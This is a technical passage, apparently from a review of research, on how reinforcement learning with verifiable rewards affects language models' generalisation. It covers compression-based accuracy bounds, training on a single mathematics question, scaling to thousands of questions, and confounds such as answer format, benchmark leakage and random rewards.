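Zhu and colleagues first use ordinary RLVR to train a *teacher*, which is Qwen3.5-4B with a LoRA of rank 64. A *student* with the same base model and a TinyLoRA then learns by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. The student has 16 trainable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. Finally, *quantisation* rounds each of these numbers to one of five values. The theorem holds however training finds the final model, so the teacher's size adds nothing to the penalty. Distillation gave better bounds than training the small student directly with RLVR, which lowered them by 15% on average.

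The mathematics student's change takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers round to a single value near zero, so the descriptions are less than half as long. Putting these lengths into Corollary 1 gives the following penalties:

| Domain | Questions | Description length in bits | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
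| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL (database queries) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The penalties match the paper's summary, which puts the bounds 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy. The paper gives the subsample size as 4,096, but the team's blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gives 14,096. The paper's figure is almost certainly right, because the larger one would lead to penalties of 4.9 to 9.8 points.

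The bound exceeds the base model's accuracy in all four domains, by 9 to 51 points. The gain is largest for database queries, where the base model scored 4%, the student scored 64%, and the bound, calculated in an appendix, is 56%. Part of that gain may come from better formatting, because a correct query received no credit unless the model enclosed it in the required tags.

Most of the questions behind these figures were not used in training. Each stage ran for 200 updates of 64 questions, so the teacher and student together were trained on at most 25,600 questions per domain, less than 6% of the smallest collection. On average, a random subsample of 4,096 mathematics questions would include at most about 230 training questions. The student's score on the subsample is therefore close to a held-out test score, and its lead over the base model is good evidence of transfer even without the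 theorem.

A true held-out test would also have given a tighter guarantee. Theorem 2 in the paper covers models chosen without reference to the test questions. With only one candidate model, the description length drops out and the penalty becomes (1 + 1/√n) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). For m = 4,096 fresh questions with n = 64 responses each, the penalty is 2.4 points instead of 10.9, and no compression is necessary. The compression bound has a practical advantage only when there are too few questions to set any aside, but it is vacuous for small collections because the descriptions take several thousand bits.

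The compression bound is of greater theoretical interest because it links generalisation to the size of the change that training made to the model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, point out that a held-out guarantee depends only on the test score and the number of test questions, and so gives little insight into what makes a model generalise. A change of less than a kilobyte improved accuracy across hundreds of thousands of mathematics questions, which rules out a stored list of answers as the main cause. The small size does not show whether the model learned to use better methods, write longer responses or follow the expected answer format, since all of these could have short descriptions.

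### Which questions and which models the guarantee covers

"New questions" here means further independent draws from the source of the training questions. The database collection has 2.5 million questions about only 16,583 databases, or about 150 per database, and the guarantee applies to new questions about the same mix of databases. For questions about new databases, it would be more appropriate to count each database as one data point. This would raise the total penalty to about 48 points and lower the student's guaranteed accuracy to roughly 16%, still above the base model's 4%.

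The base model must also be independent of the questions, because the prior has to be fixed without using them. Lamb and colleagues list this as a condition of their own bound. The mathematics questions come from a collection that was public well before Qwen3.5 was released. If its pretraining data included them, the proof does not apply as stated, and a low description length would no longer rule out memorised answers, since the answers could already be in the base model.

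Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average success. It could still hold if a few per cent of questions became unsolvable after training, like the locked problems in Yang's experiments.

Theorem 2 also allows test questions from another source, and Zhu and colleagues used it to bound each student's accuracy in the other three domains. Nine of the twelve bounds exceeded the base model's accuracy. The best result was for the mathematics student on general knowledge, with a bound 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. The worst was for the database student on mathematics, with a bound 4.0 points below. This overstates the loss because the bound is lower than the measured score. With the 2.4-point penalty calculated above, the student's measured accuracy would be only about 1.6 points below the base model's. These tests involve transfer to different kinds of task,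 so they provide little evidence about success within a family.

The main guarantee covers the compressed students, which kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The compression bound is vacuous for the teachers, which are ordinary RLVR models. Lamb and colleagues found the same when they used SFT to train *judges*, models that label text as safe or unsafe. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds even with 300,567 examples, because its descriptions were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long. A version of TinyLoRA with a description as short as 80 bits before compression gave informative bounds with as few as 792 examples. The length of the description mattered more than the size of the base model. Highly compressible changes therefore aren't peculiar to reinforcement learning, at least when the model only has to learn a label and can already do the task well.

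A vacuous bound is not evidence that a teacher memorised its training questions, because the teacher's adapter file may be much longer than necessary. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with billions of parameters trained on a handful of examples must have a short description, even if no method of compressing the parameters can find it. The paper instead describes a model by how to train it. A copy of the model generates candidate training texts, and the code records only which ones to accept. This takes few bits when the copy's predictions are already close to the original's. For pretrained models, this method gave better guarantees than compressing the parameters, and larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss. Nobody has yet reported such a code for an RLVR model.

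*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) offers another way to get a guarantee for the original model. It takes a guarantee for a simple stand-in and adds a penalty for how often the two models disagree on new questions, whose answers need not be known. If the stand-in were guaranteed to have an error rate of at most 40% and to disagree with the original on at most 10% of questions, the original's error rate could be at most 50%. The paper tests the method on small image and text classifiers. In RLVR, randomness in both models' responses would add to the disagreement, and a program can easily check answers wherever reference answers exist. A held-out test is therefore usually simpler and more precise for an ordinary RLVR model.

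## Experiments on mathematics: from one training question to tens of thousands

Compression bounds are vacuous when there are few training questions, yet RLVR can raise scores on held-out mathematics problems with only one. Other teams have trained similar models on eight, a thousand or 45,000 questions. Together, the results give a rough idea of how much each added question helps.

### One question, repeated

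In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on single problems from a pool of 1,209 in DeepScaleR. They ranked the problems by how much the model's success on each had varied from pass to pass during a trial run on the whole pool.

In the top-ranked problem, the pressure of wind on a sail varies jointly as the area of the sail and the cube of the wind's velocity. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the velocity at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, although the dataset gives 12.8. The untrained model usually got as far as the cube root, so it had very little mathematics left to learn from this problem. Of its 128 attempts, 57.8%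 ended with 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% with 12.8.

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 responses. A second problem, about a circle through three points, also worked well.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem | Format only | 65.4% | 29.2% |
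| Sail problem | Correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Circle problem | Correct answer | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both problems | Correct answer | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | Correct answer | 73.6% | 35.9% |

In the format-only run, a response earned the reward if the program could find a final answer in it, right or wrong. This reward alone produced 11.6 of the 17.4 points that training on the sail problem added to the average. Rewarding correct answers added the other 5.8. With the whole pool, the format-only average was 28.7%, and rewarding correct answers added another 7.2 points. The gain from rewarding correct answers on one question was therefore about four fifths of the gain from doing so on 1,209 questions.

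The reported scores somewhat overstate the gain from training. Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same six benchmarks. The untrained model also scored 19.6% instead of 17.6% when the training software stored it at higher numerical precision. Neither problem much affects the comparison between training on one question and training on 1,209, because the team treated both runs the same way.

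The choice of question made a large difference. The team trained the model on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of them brought its MATH-500 score to between 64.0% and 74.4%, but the other two brought it to only 54.0% and 45.0%. One of those two had a wrong reference answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either. Four of the 12 gave scores within 1.5 points of the format-only score, so the model probably learned little from them beyond format.

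A problem's topic did not predict where training on it would help. Training on the circle problem raised success on number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%, while training on one of the number theory problems raised it to only 66.1%. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its hardest step, "calculate the cube root of 2,048", the six-benchmark average reached 30.0%, barely above the format-only result. They suggest that the full problem helps more because it requires several kinds of step, which gives the model more room to explore different ways of reasoning.

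The reward still had to be roughly right. The best MATH-500 score was 74.8% when the reference answer was 12.8, but 57.0% when it was 4, an answer the untrained model sometimes gave.

### Progress after the training question is solved

Success on the sail problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalisation*. They also tracked how many MATH-500 responses put the final answer in a box, as the prompt requires:

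| Step | MATH-500 | Responses with a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 53.8% | 84% |
| 60 | 69.8% | 97% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 97% |
| 1,300 | 72.2% | 97% |
| 1,860 | 74.0% | 94% |

Nearly 34 of the 38 points came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to box its answers. The next 1,800 steps added about four. On the average of six benchmarks, the gain between steps 100 and 1,540 was 3.4 points. The late gain seems much larger with the circle problem, at 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, but part of it may only have brought the model up to the 29.2% that a format reward alone can achieve. A gain of that size implies an average of about 26% at step 500.

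Learning continues even though GRPO makes no update when all eight responses in a group are correct. The reason seems to be an *entropy bonus*, an extra term in the objective that rewards the model for varying its output and so keeps causing occasional mistakes. At a success rate of 99.9%, about one of the 1,024 responses in a step is wrong, and as the only failure in its group it gets an advantage of −2.65. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus pushes the model to explore new ways of writing, while training on the question penalises those that spoil a solution the model already has. They have not tested this explanation directly, but without the bonus there was little improvement after step 150.

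The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, or 1.4 million responses, its solutions to that problem began to mix the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. The same happened on the circle problem after about 1,800 steps. The checker tests only the final answer, so training did not penalise the nonsense. Responses to test problems remained readable, and MATH-500 accuracy was 74% at step 1,860. The same parameters thus produced better answers on hundreds of problems and nonsense on only the training problem. This fits the argument by Zhou and colleagues that one question's influence on another fades quickly as the two become less alike, at least for some kinds of change.

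Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found smaller late gains in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained models on eight random questions that each model could solve sometimes but not always, and counted a run as saturated once its training reward came within 1% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 when it saturated at step 302, and gained at most 1.5 afterwards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 32.1 points when it saturated at step 170, and gained at most 0.9 afterwards. The training objective they give has no entropy bonus, which may explain why the late gains were smaller. Generalisation after saturation is therefore probably real, but it adds little to the total gain and may depend on that bonus.

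### From one question to two thousand

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models. The table gives the average over the same six benchmarks. Apart from the full pool of 1,209 problems, the training sets consist of problems that ranked near the top or had worked well individually.

| Model | Untrained | 1 question | 4 questions | 16 questions | 1,209 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
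| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | – | 19.8% |

Training on one question gives between 59% and 87% of the gain from the full pool, and training on 16 gives at least 90% wherever the team tried it. When the distilled model, which had already learned from R1's long solutions, was trained on one question, its test scores began to fall after about 100 steps. With four or 16 questions, it kept improving for longer.

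These results depend partly on the choice of questions. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 random problems gave an average of 40.2%, the same as training on the sail problem alone. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports that GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model performs almost as well with 16 questions as with a full dataset, but worse on every benchmark with eight.

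Rahman and colleagues varied the number of random training questions from eight to 2,048. For the Qwen models, the number hardly affected held-out mathematics scores. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least 512 questions to generalise well. With eight, it reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps. Its MATH-500 score had risen 10.8 points by then but improved no further. A run with 2,048 questions scored no higher on the mathematics benchmarks at that step, but it kept improving afterwards.

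The Llama model also came closest to the memorisation that the reward permits. Its responses to the training questions were varied and ended in the right answer, but its reasoning often did not support that answer. Rahman and colleagues found that this lack of support, measured before RLVR, predicted which models would saturate quickly and generalise poorly, while the variety of responses did not. Giving a Llama base model SFT on explicit reasoning before RLVR made it learn for longer and generalise better, but SFT on the final solutions alone did not.

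Models that start stronger gain much less from a single question. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, the starting model solved 85.8% of MATH-500. Training on one random problem from a pool of 28 raised the overall average from 53.23% to 53.31%, while the MATH-500 score fell to 85.2%. A problem chosen to suit the model's current abilities raised the average to 54.16%. Gains of 30 points or more from one question seem to require a model whose initial score is well below what it can do.

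### One logic puzzle

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether one-question training works outside mathematics. On mathematics, they roughly confirmed the earlier result for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 40.8% to 65.2% after training on one selected problem and to 71.0% after training on the full dataset. Training on the full dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 32.5% to 38.6%, but training on the selected problem lowered it to 30.3%.

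The logic puzzles came from SynLogic, a generator with 35 types of puzzle. Training on the full set raised Qwen's success rate from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on only the selected puzzle gave 0.8%. That failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the model never solved the selected puzzle at the start, so its groups of responses gave no training signal.

In a more informative follow-up, Wu and colleagues trained the models on two easier puzzles, one at a time. Before training, Qwen solved the easier of the two in five of 16 attempts and Llama in three, and each model solved the harder one once in 16. Both models mastered the training puzzle within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on the other types in SynLogic. Training on one logic puzzle could therefore improve performance on others, but within a much narrower range of problems than training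 on the sail problem seemed to.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory that may explain the difference. In their simplified setting, a language model answers a question by picking a strategy from a shared library and carrying it out. For a new question, each training question adds support to the strategies that solve it, weighted by how similar the two questions are. They prove that, after training to convergence with a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model, the model answers the new question using only the strategies with the most total support, in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

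Suppose the untrained model would try strategies A, B and C on a new question with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B works. Training on one similar question that both A and B solve eliminates C, which raises the success rate on the new question from 30% to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. Training on a second, equally similar question then raises it to 100% if only B solves that question, or lowers it to zero if only A does.

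This theory fits the results of one-question training, although Cheng and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Setting out the steps and finishing with a clear answer works on almost any competition problem, so training on one problem can reinforce that strategy. Different types of logic puzzle need different procedures, so training on one type does not reinforce the procedure for another. The theory also suggests that further questions help by ruling out strategies that happened to work on the first few. It leaves out a good deal, including any improvement in the features the language model uses to recognise similar questions.

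The team's own experiments give some support to the idea that training selects among strategies. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 test questions by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 with training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. A rare strategy can easily be absent from 16 responses, so this does not show that training created new strategies.

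### Thousands of questions

Yang and colleagues provide the best comparison of larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO on 1,000, 4,000 and 45,000 questions with known answers, as baselines for *TRAPO*.

| Questions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 4.9% | 31.3% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 15.6% | 19.0% |
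| 1,000 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 52.6% | 80.2% | 34.9% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| 4,000 | 19.6% | 14.8% | 57.9% | 80.6% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 43.1% |
| 45,000 | 25.1% | 15.3% | 62.0% | 84.4% | 39.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% |

The first 1,000 questions add 20.4 points to the average score. The next 3,000 add 3.7, or about 1.2 per thousand, and the last 41,000 add 2.4, or about 0.06 per thousand. The gain per doubling of the training set also falls, from about 1.9 points between 1,000 and 4,000 questions to 0.7 between 4,000 and 45,000. Nearly all of the final 2.4 points come from AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, while scores on the other three benchmarks barely change.

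The starting score of 19.0% probably understates what the base model can do, which makes the first 1,000 questions look more valuable than they are. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model averages 37.6% in the same evaluation, and the best method that used the 45,000 questions without their answers reached 38.3%. Both scores come after further training, so neither cleanly measures the base model's ability. But Wang and colleagues raised the same base model's average on six benchmarks from 22.4% to 37.4% without any training, by putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt. RLVR on that problem reached 40.2%.

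If 38.3% is the better starting point, the three training sets add 1.1, 4.8 and 7.2 points. Most of the gain then comes after the first 1,000 questions. Returns still diminish, since 3,000 questions add more than the next 41,000, but much less sharply. The baseline therefore affects how much a small training set appears to help, but not the differences between the trained models, which are the more trustworthy part of the comparison.

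Much of a large collection may be of no use to a given model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) examined about 78,000 open mathematics problems and found that only 12.2% were in the useful range of difficulty, where a model gets some responses right and others wrong. In a set of about 7,000 problems with the same proportions of useful, too easy and too hard ones, training on only the 862 or so useful problems gave a higher average accuracy than training on all 7,000. A count of training questions can therefore greatly overstate how many affect the updates, and the useful ones change as the model improves. In tests with little data on generated tasks, *Learning from Less* (2026) found that training on mixed difficulties was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy questions alone.

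A larger training set can also mean more optimisation steps, which may help whether or not the questions are new. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) separated the effect of new questions from that of more steps by fixing the total amount of training and varying how often the model saw each question. Held-out performance depended mainly on the number of steps, and moderate repetition did little harm. Some of the apparent benefit of extra questions in the *TRAPO* comparison may therefore come from longer training.

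Reference answers are even easier to do without than questions. Trained on 4,000 questions with reference answers and 12,000 without, *TRAPO* averaged 45.6%, level with the run that used all 45,000 answers.

Diminishing returns may set in much later for other tasks. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate computer programs, using 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. Each larger set led to a higher final score, and the curve for the largest had not begun to flatten. The model had already been through SFT on such tasks, so its gains are less likely to come from just learning the format.

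### Many passes over the same questions

In the 20-pass run on MATH by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 stopped improving after the fifth pass, although success on the training problems kept rising. The last 15 passes used about 900,000 responses, eight for each of the 7,500 problems in every pass. Over the whole run, the share of training problems with at least seven correct responses out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%, so an increasing share of the training was on problems the model could already solve.

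In one-question training, the order is reversed. Success on the training question levels off first, and test scores keep rising. The amount of practice per question probably explains the difference. The sail problem received 1,024 responses at every step, so the model mastered it almost at once, while the change that helps on other problems took longer. Each MATH problem received only eight responses per pass. By the time the model had learned what was specific to each of the 7,500 problems, the improvement they shared had long since stopped. The pool of 1,209 problems followed the same pattern as MATH. Test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, although training success was still rising at step 2,000.

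The experiments suggest that RLVR makes two kinds of change. The first helps on most mathematics problems, and a model can learn most of it early and from few questions. This would explain why training on one, two or 1,209 questions brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to almost the same average, between 35.0% and 36.6%. The second improves success on particular training questions and hardly carries over to others. The sign rule is consistent with both, because only training questions benefit from updates computed on their own answers.

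A test score can also stay flat because the model loses the ability to solve some held-out problems while it learns to solve others. *RLoop* (2025) compared the validation problems that a model could solve at different points in training. The model kept solving new ones throughout, but it also became unable to solve some it had solved earlier, and these losses gradually caught up with the gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that most improvement comes from easier problems and that long training on hard ones makes the model forget some easy ones. The plateau in MATH-500 therefore shows that the net effect of later passes was close to zero, but it doesn't show that they taught the model only about its training problems.

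Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tried to separate the two kinds of change inside the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a game similar to 24 but with a target that varies. Every ten steps, they split the total change to each weight matrix into *rank-1* matrices, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. They kept only the largest, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and continued training from there.

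This procedure gave clearly lower rewards during training than ordinary GRPO, but only marginally lower test accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded components mostly raise the reward on the training questions, and call this effect *implicit reward overfitting*. A single component per matrix preserved nearly all the test accuracy, which fits well with the TinyLoRA results, where very small changes also produced most of the gain.

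The claim about overfitting is less certain. The training reward for a batch comes from responses that the model writes before it trains on that batch. Unless the run repeats questions, the model has not trained on them before, so it cannot earn a higher reward by having memorised them. The gap might instead come from different sampling conditions in training and testing. Scoring both finished models on the same training and held-out questions, with identical sampling, would show whether overfitting explains the gap.

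Some of the discarded components, though they look superfluous on a mathematics test, may preserve the model's other abilities. When Ye and colleagues reduced several finished RLVR models to their rank-1 changes, general-knowledge scores fell by about three to four points, and most models became worse at following instructions.

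## Other explanations for higher scores on held-out benchmarks: answer format, leaked questions and faulty checks

A model can score higher on held-out problems without having learned a better way to solve them. Most results on mathematics come from Qwen models and a few public benchmarks, and a program reads only the final answer of each response. Scores can therefore rise if the model starts putting its answers in the format the program reads, or if it recalls benchmark questions from its pretraining. A faulty check can also reward something other than correct work, and a gain measured with one prompt wording may disappear with another.

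### Answer format

On a multiple-choice question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, the model ended with the letter B in a box. Both responses are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared the two models on 500 questions from the same science test, ARC-Challenge. The gain from RLVR was 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 points when the same responses were rescored to include answers stated in the text.

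Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain disappeared in this way. When language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program, the figure was 77%. The measured gain depends heavily on the marking program. On the ARC-Challenge responses, a program that also accepts letters in the text gave a gain of only 1.0 point, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, only 2.1% of the gain disappeared (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%).

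These multiple-choice tests are outside the family of questions the models trained on. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models boxed 96–97% of the answers that Lyu's program could find, and the effect was close to zero. Format could still explain some of the gain in mathematics, because rereading a response cannot recover an answer the model never gave. In a pilot with another prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stated no readable answer in 45% of its responses to MMLU, and most of the gain that Lyu's program found there came from stating an answer more often.

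A format-only reward covers both effects, since it is given for any readable answer, right or wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points by rewarding correct answers, and by 13.8 points, nearly half as much, with a format reward. In the one-question experiment by Wang and colleagues, the format reward alone gave roughly four fifths of the gain on the same benchmark. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that format-only and correctness rewards performed almost equally well for the first 15 updates, after which the format-only run barely improved.

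Changing the prompt can raise scores as much without any training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with and without the official chat template, a set of markers that presents the question as part of a conversation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with it and 67.6% without it. In *Mirage or Method?*, RLVR with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B by about 30 points from a similar starting score. The setups differ, but the comparison suggests that removing the template could have produced about nine tenths of that gain.

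However, format cannot explain the gains on logic puzzles. On SynLogic, correct rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B, but the format-only reward did not improve it.

### Leaked questions

MATH-500 was public before Qwen2.5 existed, so its questions and solutions may be in the model's pretraining data. To test this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues showed models the beginning of each question and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. The table shows how often two models, given the first 60% of a question, completed the rest exactly.

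| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data included many of the older questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions correctly. That does not prove it had memorised the answers, since it may have reconstructed the questions and then solved them.

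A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model has never seen a question. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions, but Qwen3-14B, the same model after further training, completed only 7.4%. The further training evidently made the model less likely to continue a question, but it cannot have changed the pretraining data.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, to produce questions that no model could have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with up to 20 operations. In separate runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step or 700 ten-step expressions and kept 300 of each for validation. When they rewarded correct answers, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only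 wrong answers made performance collapse.

Leaked answers cannot explain success on freshly generated expressions, so this result directly supports generalisation to new instances. The reward gave partial credit, though, because the answers have many decimal places and the model almost never matches them exactly. For an answer a and a correct value b, it was essentially

1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

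If the correct value is 100, an answer of 110 still earns 0.45. Some of the improvement may therefore consist of closer approximations.

Results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks are further evidence that leakage does not explain all of the improvement. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on AIME 2025 and Minerva, although it could complete almost none of the questions in either. These gains probably did not come from recalling leaked questions, though better formatting probably accounts for part of them.

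### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. If a model can improve this much without any information about which answers are right, a similar gain from correct rewards is poor evidence that it learned from them.

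Random rewards can have a consistent effect because GRPO's cap prevents the updates from cancelling exactly. Without the cap, they should cancel on average, since every response has an average advantage of zero when chance alone decides the rewards. In a typical setting, once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the response, rewards can no longer raise it but penalties can still lower it. Once it is more than 20% below that value, only rewards can still change it.

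For a token that starts with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the cap pulls the probability down if it rises above 0.6 and up if it falls below 0.4. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, and because a probability can't exceed 1, the cap can only pull it up. Random rewards therefore make the model even more likely to write what it was already very likely to write.

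Researchers disagree about what this strengthens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of reasoning in program code without running it, which appeared in 65% of responses before training with spurious rewards and over 90% after. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that it is mainly memorised solutions. They found that responses from before and after training with random rewards overlapped much more on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation (0.60 against about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). But solutions to familiar types of problem would probably overlap more even without leakage.

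*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, adds a third view, that the bias from the cap is too small to matter and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. According to the review, the question is still open, partly because the studies use different prompts, caps and models. The review also reports that the gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. Leakage could explain this, but AIME problems are also harder than most of those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps on easier problems might not be enough to solve them.

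*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help without leakage. Its experiments used DeepScaleR for training because none of that dataset's sources are in the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This does not fully answer the objection, since the leakage explanation is about the test questions. DeepScaleR also includes AMC and AIME problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many questions from those contests.

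### Models that can already do the task

*Mirage or Method?* proposes that random rewards and training on a single example both work when the base model is already good at the task. The paper calls this *model–task alignment* and measures it by pass@k. A model with a high pass@k often produces at least one correct answer in k attempts, so even uninformative training may be enough to make it answer correctly more often.

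Qwen shows both leakage and competence on mathematics, so the team looked for tasks where a model has one without the other. They used Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of KOR-Bench, a test meant to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete these questions when given only their beginnings, but both had a high pass@k on them. The team trained on DeepScaleR for mathematics and on SynLogic for the other three tests.

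| Model and test | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 79.6% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 31.5% |
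| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The results on Operation show that random rewards can raise scores without leaked questions. Random rewards also helped Llama there, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. But Llama gained about as much from the format-only reward as from random or incorrect rewards, so it may only have learned to present its answers properly. Qwen gained much more from random rewards than from the format-only reward.

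Other rows fit the hypothesis less well. Qwen was weak on SynLogic but still gained 8.7 points from random rewards. It had a high pass@k on Counterfactual, but incorrect rewards lowered its score there. Competence seems to make gains from uninformative rewards more likely, but it does not reliably predict them.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that random rewards bring out existing skills. The training questions were sequences of random tokens, and the rewards were random too. One version included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while the other used the tokens alone. Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions in an OLMo 2 model, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training questions contained no mathematics to learn, so any improvement must have come from what the models could already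 do when asked.

The difference in scores between training with correct rewards and training with uninformative ones is more useful for judging generalisation than the total gain. For Qwen, correct rewards beat random ones by 13.5 points on MATH-500 and by 32.4 on SynLogic. The gap on MATH-500 might have been smaller with longer training, but on SynLogic the correct answers clearly mattered. Rewarding Qwen for giving its own most common answer, without using reference answers, brought it to 69.4% on MATH-500 but only 2.8% on SynLogic.

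### Correct answers by guessing

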